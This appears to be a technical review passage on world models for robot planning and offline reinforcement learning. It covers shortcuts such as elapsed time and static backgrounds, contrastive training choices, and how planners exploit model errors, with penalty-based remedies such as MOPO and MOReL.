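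Retimed clips supply the variation in pace that the agents on the line lacked. But this is a single illustrated example, and it doesn't show that the faulty model relied on elapsed time, because guessing the usual motion from the first image would have produced the same video. The test also didn't involve a planner. Researchers have published few direct tests of elapsed time in planners, and none of the experiments described here trains a world model on episodes with a common schedule and then checks whether a planner can use the model to wait. A basic test would insert waits into recorded action sequences and measure whether the predicted positions lag by the right amount.

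### Models tied to one time step

Planners do have direct tests for a related fault, in which a model depends on the length of a time step instead of the time since the start. A model trained on images 2.5 milliseconds apart learns how far things move in 2.5 milliseconds. If a slower camera delivers an image every 50 milliseconds, one prediction covers only a twentieth of the gap. Applying the model 20 times covers all of it, but errors can build up. According to *Unlocking Temporal Generalization in Hamiltonian Video Dynamics Models* (2026), most world models are tied to a single frame rate.

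Nhu, Son and Lin (2025), in *Time-Aware World Model for Adaptive Prediction and Control*, give the model the step length Δt as an input. The simpler of their two versions predicts the next internal state z′ from the present state z and the action a:

z′ = z + d(z, a, Δt) · τ(Δt), with τ(Δt) = max(0, log₁₀ Δt + 5).

Here d is a neural network, Δt is in seconds, and τ is a scaling factor unrelated to Kendall's τ. Multiplying by Δt itself prevented training from converging on some tasks. The logarithm narrows the range, so increasing Δt from 2.5 to 50 milliseconds raises τ only from 2.40 to 3.70, and the network has to learn the rest of the difference. Nhu and colleagues chose a step length between 1 and 50 milliseconds for each training episode.

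In tests with the same planner on nine simulated robot tasks, the time-aware model outperformed one trained only on 2.5-millisecond steps, which repeated each action to fill longer steps. On a faucet-opening task, the time-aware model still succeeded about 90 percent of the time with 50-millisecond steps.

On three tasks, Nhu and colleagues also trained models at other fixed step lengths. Those trained at 10 milliseconds or more never succeeded at any step length. These models never learned the tasks, so their failure is not evidence of overfitting to a time step. All the time-aware and single-step models gathered their own data during training, so the experiments don't show how large the problem is when models train on a fixed dataset.

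Policies can have the same fault. If an object on a conveyor belt moves 2 cm between two images, its speed is 1 meter per second if the images are 20 milliseconds apart, but 0.1 meters per second if they are 200 milliseconds apart. *Chronos Policy* (Wang, Clark and Song, 2026) gives the policy the time of each image and each planned action. In a simulated task of picking objects from a moving belt, this policy succeeded 82.0 percent of the time with normal timing, compared with 73.1 percent for a standard policy. With delays of up to 200 milliseconds between observation and action, it succeeded 76.4 percent of the time, compared with 1.8 percent for the standard policy.

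Part of this gap comes from varying the timing during training. Varying it without timestamps raised the standard policy's average success under altered timing from 6.3 to 26.9 percent.

Wang and colleagues' policy uses only the differences between timestamps. Adding ten seconds to every timestamp leaves these differences unchanged, so the policy can learn how old an image is without learning how long the episode has lasted. *World Models Under Asynchronous Sensor Observations* (2026) similarly treats the time since the last observation and the scheduled time of the next one as useful inputs to a world model.

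### When time belongs in the input

Suppose two episodes reach the same physical state, one after 5 seconds and the other after 20. If the same action has the same effects and is equally good in both, elapsed time adds no useful information beyond the state, and a model that relies on it is using a shortcut. Elapsed time does matter when the task has a deadline or the environment drifts over time.

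In a task designed by Pardo and colleagues, a car is stuck in a slow queue and earns a reward only if it reaches an exit before a deadline. Staying in the queue moves it forward one slot with probability 0.5. Overtaking does so with probability 0.8 but causes a crash with probability 0.1. If the car is one slot from the exit with one step left, it should overtake, because 0.8 is more than 0.5. With two steps left, it should stay in the queue first and overtake only if it hasn't moved. That succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90, while overtaking at once, and again if it neither moves nor crashes, succeeds with probability 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88.

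The best action therefore depends on the time remaining, and a policy or value estimate needs that time as an input. A world model of the road doesn't need it, because the probabilities are the same at every step and a planner can count the remaining steps itself.

Researchers often stop episodes after a fixed number of steps to restart the robot somewhere else, even though the time limit isn't part of the task. A walking robot that is still upright at step 300 could have kept collecting rewards, but a program that treats the cutoff like a fall assigns no value to those later rewards. With a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, the value of walking forever is 100. If 1 in 300 steps appears to end the episode for good, the estimate falls to 1 / (1 − 0.99 × 299/300), or about 75.

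Elapsed time is the wrong input when a task has no deadline. Pardo and colleagues instead keep the estimated value of the next state in the training target when an episode reaches its time limit, and drop it only after a true termination, such as a fall. On the one-legged robot Hopper, a policy trained this way on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

Distinguishing falls from time-limit cutoffs matters more in offline learning because the behavior policy affects where episodes appear to end. The starting point looks like a place where episodes end if the agent stays there until the cutoff, but not if it leaves immediately. If a log marks falls and cutoffs with the same flag, a learner may be unable to tell them apart. The log also needs to include the state after the last action, because the corrected target uses that state's value.

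**Drift during data collection.** If someone waxes the table halfway through recording, the same push might move a block 10 cm in the early episodes and 20 cm in the later ones. A model that pools the two halves equally predicts 15 cm, which is wrong for both. The episode's date would help the model distinguish them, but the time elapsed within the episode would not. If the wax slowly wears off, the model also has to forecast how slippery the table will be when the policy is in use.

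*Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (Ada, Martius and colleagues, 2025) addresses a version of this problem in which the agent's observations are off by an amount that changes over time. Its method generates several candidates for the agent's true state and combines them with a forecast of the error from a general-purpose time-series model. The method consistently outperformed competing methods on standard offline tasks with added errors from real-world time series.

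## Representations that record the episode instead of the state

Unlike elapsed time, which advances in the same way in every episode, the wallpaper behind a robot stays constant within an episode and changes only when someone moves the robot to another room. A world model that predicts pixels has to reproduce the wallpaper whether or not it matters. Many newer world models learn what to represent as well as how to predict it, and training can lead them to represent the wallpaper and leave out the robot.

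### Predicting features instead of pixels

LeWorldModel, one of the models in the AnyGoal tests, is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder network turns each image into a latent z_t, which is a list of numbers, and a predictor network uses the latent and an action to predict the next latent. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, train both networks together on recorded images and actions by minimizing

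‖ẑ_{t+1} − z_{t+1}‖² + λ · (penalty on latents whose distribution is not Gaussian),

where ẑ is the predicted latent and z the encoded one.

The first term alone has a useless solution, called collapse, in which the encoder outputs the same latent for every image and the prediction is always right. The penalty prevents collapse by forcing the latents to spread out evenly in every direction across the training images. A planner scores each rollout by how close its final latent is to the latent of a goal image.

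A latent that encodes only the background, and not the robot, satisfies both terms of this objective if the background is constant within each episode and differs between episodes. Copying the current latent predicts the next one perfectly, and the differences between episodes provide the spread. Such a latent is useless for planning, because every action sequence leaves it unchanged and so ends equally far from the goal.

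### A dot on a fixed background

Sobal and colleagues (2022) were the first to demonstrate this failure in the JEPA family, in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*. Their videos show a dot moving in a unit square for 17 frames, and each action is the dot's displacement, at most 0.14. The background is either random pixels or a photograph. It changes every frame in some videos and stays fixed throughout the video in others. After training on a million videos, they froze the networks and fitted a linear readout of the dot's position from the predicted latents.

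The JEPA models located the dot at least as well as a model that reconstructs images when the backgrounds changed. They failed when the backgrounds were fixed, even though Sobal and colleagues tuned every method separately for each type and strength of noise. The reconstruction model kept working with fixed backgrounds up to 1.5 times as bright as the dot.

One of the JEPA models used a training loss called VICReg, which adds two penalties to the prediction error. One applies if any number in the latent varies too little across videos, and the other applies if two numbers vary together. If the encoder copies pixel values from the background and the predictor returns its input unchanged, the prediction error is zero because the next frame has the same background. The first penalty is also zero if the noise is strong enough, and the second is zero because the pixels are independent. The total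 loss is then zero, so no latent that tracks the dot can have a lower loss.

A latent that tracks the dot could also have a prediction error near zero, since the predictor can use the action to work out where the dot will go. Training probably favors the background because copying a fixed background is easier to learn than predicting how a dot moves. The background also has 784 independent pixels, enough to fill a latent of 512 numbers, while the dot has only two coordinates. But the number of pixels can't be the whole explanation, because a single stationary dot has the same effect.

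Sobal and colleagues showed this with three dots in separate color channels. Known actions moved one dot, unknown actions moved another, and the third stayed still within each video but changed position between videos. The table gives the typical error in the position read from the latent.

| Method | Dot moved by known actions | Dot moved by unknown actions | Stationary dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA with VICReg | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
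| JEPA with a contrastive loss | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Predicting the action from two frames | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
| Reconstructing the image | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Training on the true positions | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| Always guessing the center | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.289 |

Both JEPA models encoded the stationary dot's position but mostly failed to encode the position of the dot a planner could control. The contrastive model did no better on the controllable dot than on the unpredictable one. Its error of 0.193 is close to the 0.180 that a model trained on true positions gets for the unpredictable dot, where only the starting point can be known. The contrastive model may therefore have encoded the dots' starting points but not their movement.

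Sobal and colleagues tested only toy videos, but they speculate that a JEPA trained on dashcam recordings might represent the clouds, which are easy to predict, instead of the traffic.

### Why the background wins

Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, explain the result in terms of information. The penalty against collapse fixes how much information the latent must carry. They prove that, among all sets of features that carry this amount, ideal training selects the set whose present values carry the most information about its own next values.

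Suppose a latent can hold exactly 3 bits. If there are eight equally likely backgrounds, recording the background takes all 3 bits, and the current background reveals all 3 bits of the next one. Recording the position of a ball in one of eight cells on a ring also takes 3 bits, but if the ball moves left or right at random, its current cell reveals only 2 of the 3 bits of its next cell. A latent trained to maximize this predictive information therefore records the background instead of the ball.

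Giving the predictor an action that determines the ball's direction would raise the ball's score to 3 bits and produce a tie. Levy and colleagues therefore expect action-conditioned models to favor whatever an agent can affect, but they have not tested this with real actions. The three-dot experiment casts some doubt on this expectation, because the predictor received the actions and the latent still favored the stationary dot.

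Other results fit this account. Levy and colleagues cite work by Karmann and colleagues in which a JEPA trained on the video game Pong encoded the slowly changing score and suppressed the ball. They also cite an experiment in which the latent mostly encoded a fixed pattern, even a small one, but did not encode the same kind of pattern when it changed at every frame. Whether a feature counts as slow depends on the time between frames, so a model might encode the ball at a high frame rate but not at a low one.

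A representation can keep a feature that is hard to predict if that feature helps predict others. For example, the color of a traffic light may change at random but indicate whether a cyclist will stop. In small synthetic image sequences, Levy and colleagues found that such a light became easier to decode from the latent as its influence on the other images grew.

### Negatives from other episodes and from the same one

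Contrastive training prevents collapse by comparison. The model predicts a latent ẑ and has to pick the true next latent z, called the positive, out of a group that also contains wrong answers, called negatives. The usual loss is InfoNCE:

ℓ = −log [ exp s(ẑ, z) / ( exp s(ẑ, z) + Σ exp s(ẑ, z⁻) ) ].

Here s measures the similarity of two latents, and the sum runs over the negatives z⁻. The loss is low when the prediction resembles the positive much more than it resembles any negative.

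Most methods take the negatives from other episodes, at the same time step. The alternative is to take them from other time steps of the same episode. For example, suppose there are one positive and nine negatives, and two latents have a similarity of 5 if they match and 0 if they don't. A latent that records only the background matches every frame of its own episode and none from the others. Suppose a latent that records only the dot's position matches one of the nine negatives from other episodes, or two of the nine from the same episode, because the dot happens to be in nearly the same place.

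| What the latent records | Loss, negatives from other episodes | Loss, negatives from the same episode |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.06 | 2.30 |
| Position | 0.72 | 1.11 |

Recording the background gives a lower loss than recording the position when the negatives come from other episodes. If they come from the same episode, the background doesn't help tell the ten candidates apart, so recording it gives a loss of log 10, or 2.30, the same as guessing, and training favors recording the position.

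However, negatives from the same episode make elapsed time a shortcut. They come from different time steps than the positive, so an on-screen timer would distinguish all of them from it. The timer doesn't help with the standard negatives, which share the positive's time step.

### Noise that lasts as long as the episode

Gulati and Nemenman (2026), in *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, compared the two choices on Sobal and colleagues' moving dot and on real videos of a swinging pendulum. They used Sobal and colleagues' contrastive JEPA for the dot and DySIB for the pendulum. DySIB is a quite different method that compresses pairs of frames into a few numbers, but it also trains with InfoNCE. The pendulum training set had 1,000 videos of 60 frames each.

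They added noise that could last for any length of time. Measured from its average, the noise in each pixel follows

η_t = α η_{t−1} + √(1 − α²) ξ_t,

where ξ_t is a fresh random value. Two frames k steps apart then have a noise correlation of e^(−k/τ), where τ = −1/ln α is the correlation time. At α = 0 every frame has new noise, and at α = 1 the pattern never changes within an episode. In an episode of T = 17 frames with τ also at 17, neighboring frames have a correlation of 0.94, and the first and last frames still have one of 0.39.

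With negatives from other episodes, both methods handled changing noise about as well as networks trained on the true positions or angles. When the noise was a fixed pattern, their errors rose with its strength to nearly the level of random guessing. A version of DySIB with a two-dimensional latent showed why. Without noise, the latents formed a ring, and position on the ring corresponded to the pendulum's angle. Fixed noise broke the ring into a separate cluster for each video.

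For the dot, the error grew steadily with τ and rose most sharply where τ was about equal to T. Longer episodes moved the sharpest rise to longer-lasting noise, but they didn't help with a pattern that lasted the whole episode, because every added frame contained the pattern too. More episodes didn't help either, because each one has its own distinguishing pattern.

Drawing the negative examples from the same episode fixed both methods without changing the architecture or the images. Under fixed noise, their errors now tracked those of the networks trained on true values, and the pendulum's ring reappeared.

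Some error remained for the dot when τ was close to T. Such noise changes little from one frame to the next, so it is easy to predict, but it changes enough over an episode to separate the positive from distant frames. The peak was barely noticeable until the noise was more than about twice as bright as the dot. When the noise was three times as bright, the peak shrank as episodes grew longer but remained at every length tested.

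The repair also requires each episode to pass through a wide range of states. If a pendulum hangs still, all the frames in its video are alike, and the encoder can't learn the angle by comparing them. Episodes that revisit the same states cause another problem. Once a pendulum has completed a full swing, some negatives show it in the same position as the positive, so training pushes apart the representations of identical states.

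For the dot, Gulati and Nemenman reported the result from the best of 50 combinations of training settings, chosen by how well the dot's true position could be read from the latent. They did the same for both kinds of negatives, so the comparison is fair, but an engineer who doesn't know the true positions couldn't choose settings this way. Gulati and Nemenman also measured only what could be read from the latents, not whether a planner could use them.

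### Trajectory clusters in puzzles

Ziarko, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) report planning results in *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning*. They trained encoders on recorded solutions and random scrambles of five puzzles, so that the distance between two latents would indicate how many moves separate the states. One puzzle was Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes through a maze to marked squares. Each recorded game has its own maze, so the walls identify the game, as the wallpaper does.

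When the negatives came from other games, the encoder quickly learned to identify states from the same game with nearly 100 percent accuracy. But the distances between its latents barely reflected the number of moves between states, because all the states from one maze formed a tight cluster. The same thing happened in Digit Jumper, where the numbers on the board stay the same throughout a game. Ziarko and colleagues describe the clustered latents as useless for planning.

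They explain the failure with an identity. Let X be a state, X₊ a later state from the same game and C the constant part, such as the walls. If X shows the walls completely, then

I(X; X₊ | C) = I(X; X₊) − I(X₊; C),

where I is mutual information. The standard loss rewards I(X; X₊), which includes whatever the walls reveal. Comparing states only within one maze subtracts that part.

CRTR doesn't require anyone to specify which part of a state is constant. It draws two pairs of states, instead of one, from each recorded game in a training batch, so that some of the negatives come from the same game. Ziarko and colleagues then tested the latents without search. At each step, the program made the move that led to the state closest to the goal in latent distance. The table gives the average number of moves to a solution.

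| Puzzle | CRTR | Negatives from other games only | Network trained to predict the number of moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubik's Cube | 448.7 | 1,830.3 | Never solved |
| 15-puzzle (sliding tiles) | 82.4 | 119.5 | 1,054.3 |

CRTR solved every cube this way within 6,000 moves, although any cube can be solved in 26. With a search that could examine 6,000 positions, it solved 63 percent of cubes, in an average of 57 moves. With the standard negatives, the same search solved 54 percent, in an average of 63 moves. In tests with search, CRTR helped most in Sokoban and Digit Jumper, the two puzzles with a constant part. A Rubik's Cube has no constant part, but each move leaves most of it unchanged, so states from the same scramble still resemble one another.

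These programs were given the rules of each puzzle and used the latents only to measure distance. A Sokoban encoder can therefore safely discard the walls, because the rules still prevent the player from walking through them. A learned world model lacks this protection, so if its latent leaves out the walls, its rollouts can pass through them. The same goes for other constants that affect the outcome, such as a block's weight.

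Ziarko and colleagues also found that using only negatives from the same game made performance worse, whereas Gulati and Nemenman succeeded with only same-episode negatives. The difference probably comes from how much of the state space one episode covers. The dot can cross much of its square in 17 frames. A training scramble of 21 moves visits about 20 of the cube's 4.3 × 10¹⁹ states, so comparisons within it provide little information about how states in different scrambles relate. Robot recordings also tend to cover a small part of what is possible, so a mixture looks like the safer choice for robots. On recordings of a simulated robot hand, latent distances learned with the mixture ordered the states of an episode almost correctly, with a rank correlation above 0.9. With the standard negatives, the correlation was 0.5 to 0.8, depending on the task.

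### Static patches in robot video

Large robot models have a related problem even when trained without negatives. A world-action model jointly predicts a robot's next actions and the features of future images. In *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning*, Zhao, Sheng and colleagues (2026) trained such models, including the image encoder, on 245 hours of robot recordings. They prevented collapse with the common technique of using a slowly updated copy of the encoder to produce the prediction targets.

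To see what the features captured, researchers divided the variance of each image patch's features into differences between recordings and changes over time within a recording. The share from changes over time fell quickly during training. The features still differed from scene to scene, so they hadn't collapsed, but they contained less and less information about movement.

Zhao and colleagues trace this to two causes. One is that the loss averages over all patches in an image, and most of them show something static, like a table or a wall. If 90 out of 100 patches are static, the moving arm and the object it handles account for only a tenth of the average.

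The other cause is in the moving patches. Suppose the squared error is 0.01 in each static patch and 1 in each moving patch, for an average of 0.109. If the encoder halves the scale of the features that represent movement, the error in the moving patches falls to 0.25 and the average to 0.034. The loss drops by more than two thirds without any improvement in prediction.

Standard protections against collapse don't prevent an encoder from recording only the static scene. Features of the static scene can vary between recordings with the Gaussian distribution that LeWorldModel's penalty encourages. A slowly updated target encoder only delays the shift toward these features, because its own features drift in the same direction.

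As a remedy, Zhao and colleagues split the prediction error over four future frames into a constant component and components that change over time, and give the changing ones twice the weight. They also leave nearly static patches out of the loss. They tested the models on LIBERO-Plus, which varies the backgrounds, lighting, camera positions and other conditions of the LIBERO tasks. Reweighting raised the success rate from 30.43 to 35.50 percent, and adding the patch filter raised it to 36.90 percent.

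The gain is modest, perhaps because the original features already contained some information about movement. A linear readout of the gripper's velocity from the predicted features had an R² of 0.54 before reweighting and 0.59 after it. Reweighting helped most when the background, lighting or layout had changed, as one would expect if the original features relied too heavily on the static scene.

### What action labels add

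A fixed background is the extreme case of noise that persists over time. In Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, the example is an agent with a camera that walks past a pond with ducks. The ducks move, and their present positions help predict their next ones, but the agent has no influence on them. Efroni and colleagues split the state into a part s that actions can change and an exogenous part ξ that changes by itself:

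T(s′, ξ′ | s, ξ, a) = T(s′ | s, a) · T_ξ(ξ′ | ξ).

If the path has 20 positions and each of ten ducks can be on either side of the pond, there are 20 × 2¹⁰ = 20,480 states, although only the 20 positions matter for the walk. A contrastive method can use the ducks to tell real transitions from false ones, so it may learn a separate state for every combination.

The problem is worse if the log contains only video. Misra, Saran and colleagues (2024) proved in *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning* that predicting future frames and contrastive training both recover the relevant state from video if the noise is independent from frame to frame. They also proved that if exogenous noise persists over time, learning from video can require exponentially more data than learning from recordings with action labels. This second result applies to any compact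 representation that stays frozen while the agent learns its task.

If an agent controls one of ten dots that each jump left or right at random, a video of the dots looks the same whichever one it controls. A representation learned from the video alone, with room for only a few dots, may well leave out the one that matters. With action labels, ten steps are usually enough to find it. If the agent picks its actions at random, any given other dot matches all ten with a probability of 1/1,024, and the chance that at least one of the other nine does is less than 1 percent.

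Misra and colleagues' experiments in a grid world and two scenarios from the shooting game *ViZDoom* agree with the theory. Contrastive training was especially likely to fail under persistent noise, because it could minimize its loss using the noise alone. Predicting future frames performed better at first but deteriorated quickly as the noise increased. ACRO, which learns from action labels, continued to perform well.

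Action labels help more when the model has to predict them than when it only receives them as input, because a fixed background can't reveal which action the agent took. Sobal and colleagues' predictor received every action but could reach zero loss without using any of them. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, using the error in predicted actions to train the image features raised success on LIBERO-Plus from 16.25 to 30.43 percent.

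Predicting only the latest action can discard too much information, as the inverse-dynamics row of the three-dot table shows for the stationary dot. It can also give different agent positions the same representation. On a line of cells, the agent's position modulo three is enough to tell a step left from a step right, so cells 1, 4 and 7 could be represented identically. Efroni and colleagues' algorithm instead predicts the whole sequence of actions that led to an image. The number of episodes it needs depends on the number of agent positions and actions, but not on the ducks.

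That guarantee assumes that actions have nearly deterministic effects and that the algorithm can choose its own action sequences to try, which a fixed log doesn't allow. The behavior policy that produced the log may also have reacted to the noise. If the person steering the agent stopped whenever the ducks came close, the ducks would help predict the recorded actions, and training the representation to predict those actions could make it encode the ducks again.

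## How planning seeks out the model's errors

Even a world model that represents everything relevant makes some errors. Testing it on recorded steps averages these errors, so large errors in rare situations barely affect the result. A planner, however, favors plans whose returns the model overestimates, so a model that is accurate on average can still lead the planner to choose bad plans.

### The best-looking plan

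Picking the plan with the highest predicted return leads to overestimation, just as picking the highest of many value estimates does, and a planner compares far more options. The more plans it compares, the larger the overestimate tends to be. If all the plans are equally good and the prediction errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the highest predicted return is too high by an average of 1.5 with 10 plans, 2.5 with 100, and 3.2 with 1,000.

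Choosing among equally good plans does not lower the true return, and if the plans differ in quality, the search also finds better ones. If the true returns and the model's errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking of 1,000 plans appears to be 4.6 above average but is actually 2.3 above.

Selection does more harm when the model's errors are larger for some plans than for others. Suppose 990 plans follow logged routes, have a true return of 0, and have errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The other 10 leave the logged routes, have a true return of −1, and have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The root-mean-square error across all 1,000 plans is only 0.14. Yet the planner picks one of the 10 bad plans about 62 percent of the time, because a single overestimate of more than about 1.3 among them is enough.

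### Errors that grow along a rollout

A prediction can also go wrong when there is only one plan and nothing to select. Each step of a rollout starts from the previous prediction, so it inherits the earlier error and adds its own. Let e_t be the distance between the predicted and true states after t steps, and let ε be the largest error the model makes in a single step from a correct state. If one step can stretch the distance between two nearby states by a factor of at most L, then

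e_{t+1} ≤ L · e_t + ε.

If the model starts from a correct state, its error after H steps is at most ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)). The table gives this limit for a model that misplaces a block by up to 1 mm per step.

| Stretching factor L | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 mm | 9.9 mm |
| 1.0 | 10 mm | 50 mm |
| 1.1 | 16 mm | 1,164 mm |

A policy that reacts to the state adds to the stretching, because a wrong predicted state also leads to a different action. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, include this effect by setting L = L_f(1 + L_π), where L_f measures how sensitive the dynamics are to changes in state and action, and L_π measures how sensitive the policy is to the state. If the discount factor γ times L is below 1, they prove that the predicted return of a policy differs from its true return by at most

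ε_rew / (1 − γ) + ε_dyn · γ L_r (1 + L_π) / [(1 − γ)(1 − γL)].

Here ε_rew and ε_dyn are the largest one-step errors in the reward and the next state, and L_r is the reward's sensitivity. With γ = 0.9, L_r = 1 and L_π = 0.1, the formula multiplies the reward error by 10. It multiplies the next-state error by 91 if L_f is 0.9, and by 990 if L_f is 1.

Timor and colleagues checked the formula in 525 simulated cases with deterministic dynamics. The true difference never exceeded the formula's limit, but in the median case the limit was about 65 times the true difference. The formula is therefore more useful for finding what makes errors grow than for predicting their size.

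Compounding can make a plan look better or worse than it is. Selection then favors the plans that it makes look better.

### A wrong reward off the logged path

One wrong prediction is enough to mislead a planner if it overstates the value of a state the planner can reach. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) gives an example with four regions. From the first region, action 1 leads to a second region, and from there action 3 leads to a goal with a reward of 1 at every step. Action 2 leads from the first region to a trap where every action has a negative reward. The behavior policy almost never takes action 2, so the log contains almost no data from the trap, and the model wrongly predicts a reward of 20 for one state there.

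Suppose this state accounts for one in 100,000 recorded steps and its true reward is −1. The squared error there is 21², or 441, but it adds only 0.0044 to the average over the log, so the model can still have a low average error. The best policy in the model always takes action 2 to reach the predicted reward of 20. In the real environment, that policy enters the trap and never collects the reward of 1 that the behavior policy earned.

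A model can also merge states that differ mainly in the results of actions the behavior policy rarely takes. In a second example, suppose the agent reaches one state 99 percent of the time and another 1 percent of the time. Action 2 earns 2 in the common state and loses 200 in the rare one. The behavior policy nearly always takes action 1, which makes the two states about equally valuable, so a representation fitted to its experience can treat them as one. If the agent then learns that action 2 sometimes earns 2 and starts always taking it, its average reward is 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 200 = −0.02.

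To prevent this, Delgrange and colleagues limit how much each update can change the policy. The ratio of an action's new probability to its old one must stay between 2 − C and C, for some C between 1 and 2. With C = 1.5, an action with a probability of 0.001 needs 16 updates to exceed 50 percent. Their agents learn online, so they would enter the trap slightly more often after each update, and the new data would correct the reward long before action 2 became common. An offline learner making the same small updates would get no such data and could still end up in the trap.

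### Why some wrong ranking is unavoidable

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation by how two models rank policies. Let J_T(π) be the average return of policy π if the environment follows the transition probabilities T. Two sets of transition probabilities T and T′ are exploitable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

A policy can score higher in the learned model than another policy that is better in the real environment. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of a maze model that lets the agent pass through a wall and reach the goal in three steps instead of seven. A policy that walks into the wall then scores higher in the model than one that goes around it.

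The main theorem says that any two models are exploitable if they meet these conditions:

- The numbers of states and actions are finite, and every state is reachable.
- Neither model gives all the policies the same return.
- The models don't rank all the policies identically.
- The set of policies contains an open set, meaning some policy together with every policy sufficiently close to it.

The proof compares the directions in which small changes to a policy raise its return under each model. If the directions differ anywhere, some small change raises the return under one model and lowers it under the other, which produces a wrongly ranked pair of policies. If they agree everywhere, the models must rank all policies identically, which the conditions rule out.

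Considering only good policies doesn't help, because the theorem also covers the set of all policies within any fixed distance of the best return. Considering only nearly deterministic policies doesn't help either. With a finite list of policies, exploitation is sometimes avoidable, but nobody has found a simple condition that guarantees it can be avoided.

The theorem doesn't say that a planner will find the wrongly ranked pair, or that the difference in return matters. A second result limits its size. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of next states, over all states and actions. For rewards between 0 and 1, the models can't disagree about a pair of policies by more than ε in both directions if the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most

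½ [ 1 + ε + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ].

For δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, this gives a horizon of 11 steps. With γ = 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps, and the same δ allows disagreements of up to about 50 in either direction, half the largest possible return. Keeping them below 1 would require a δ of about 0.0001. The limit is exact in the worst case, so it can't be improved without further assumptions. Using it to certify a planner would also require a bound on δ for actions missing from the log, which the log alone can't provide.

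### Model bias and policy shift

Luo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SAMBO-RL*, separate the model's errors from the effects of training on another policy's data. They divide the probability of a trajectory in the training data by its probability when the new policy acts in the real environment. This ratio is a product of two parts:

[product over steps of q(s′ | s, a) / p(s′ | s, a)] × [product over steps of π_c(a | s) / π(a | s)].

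Here q is the model, p the real environment, π_c the policy that produced the data and π the policy being trained. The first part is model bias. Small errors in the model's probabilities multiply over a trajectory, so training can give the trajectory's return far too much or too little weight and misestimate values.

The second part is policy shift. If π takes the right action with probability 0.9 at each of ten steps, and the behavior policy took it with probability 0.5, successful trajectories are 1.8¹⁰, or about 357, times rarer in the log than under π. According to Luo and colleagues, this mismatch pulls the new policy back toward the old one and slows learning. They observed both effects on a small one-dimensional grid. Rollouts by the current policy have only the first problem, and logged steps have only the second, but many methods train on a mixture of the two.

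Luo and colleagues correct both by changing the reward to

log r + α log(p/q) + β log(π/π_c).

On average, the α term penalizes steps where the model differs from the environment. The β term rewards the policy for departing from the behavior policy, the opposite of what imitation terms do in many offline methods. Since p is unknown, a classifier estimates p/q by learning to tell logged transitions from generated ones. For actions missing from the log, the classifier has no real transitions to learn from, so its estimate is unreliable too.

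### Penalties, halts and lower values

Other methods make uncertain parts of the model less attractive. MOPO, which appeared earlier as a comparison for FOCUS, subtracts a penalty from the reward at every step of a rollout. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, derive it from an identity. Let G(s, a) be the average true value of the next state the model predicts, minus the average true value of the real next state. A policy's return in the model exceeds its real return by exactly γ times the expected total of G along its rollouts. If u(s, a) is at least as large as the model's error and c is a suitable constant, a policy's total penalized reward

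r(s, a) − λu(s, a), with λ = γc,

is never more than its true return. This gives a guarantee much like the one for pessimistic value estimates. The learned policy falls short of the best one by at most 2λ times the expected total of u along the best policy's rollouts.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, c can be 100. If a model omits a 2 percent chance that a push knocks the block off the table, the penalty is 0.99 × 100 × 0.02 = 1.98, about twice the largest possible reward for one step. In practice, engineers choose a λ that works. MOPO also replaces u with the largest standard deviation that any of several networks predicts for the next state and reward, which may be smaller than the real error.

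The penalty still allowed MOPO to go beyond the behavior in the log. On recordings of HalfCheetah learning to run, with rewards changed to favor jumping, MOPO earned an average of 4,017, compared with 2,971 without the penalty. The best recorded episode earned 1,809 under the changed rewards. But the penalty doesn't always help. On Hopper's medium-expert log, which combines recordings of a fully trained policy and a weaker one, MOPO scored 23.7 with the penalty and 56.0 without it.

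*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) tested several values of the penalty weight λ on recordings from ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. At 0.5 or less, the policy exploited the model's errors. A value of 1 worked well, and at 2 or more the policy became too cautious. The imagined reward was high with the small penalties, so it could not be used to detect the problem.

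*MOReL* (2020) uses a cutoff instead. If a state-action pair is unknown, the rollout receives a large negative reward and moves to a state called HALT, which it can never leave. In the practical version, according to *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a pair counts as unknown if the next-state predictions of any two networks in an ensemble differ by more than a threshold. Suppose a route has two uncertain steps, each with a MOPO penalty of 1, followed by a reward of 10. Ignoring discounting, MOPO values the route at 8 and may take it. MOReL halts at the first uncertain step if the difference there exceeds the threshold.

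Both methods depend on a good estimate of uncertainty. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) found such estimates inaccurate in some cases, so their method, COMBO, avoids them. It extends conservative Q-learning to world models by training a value network on logged and generated steps and lowering the values of generated state-action pairs outside the log's support.

*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found, however, that a model's error doesn't always grow with distance from the logged data. Uncertainty penalties were good at detecting large model errors but worse at detecting unfamiliar data, so they can leave a policy free to act in unfamiliar situations where the model still predicts well.

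### Overestimation with a perfect model

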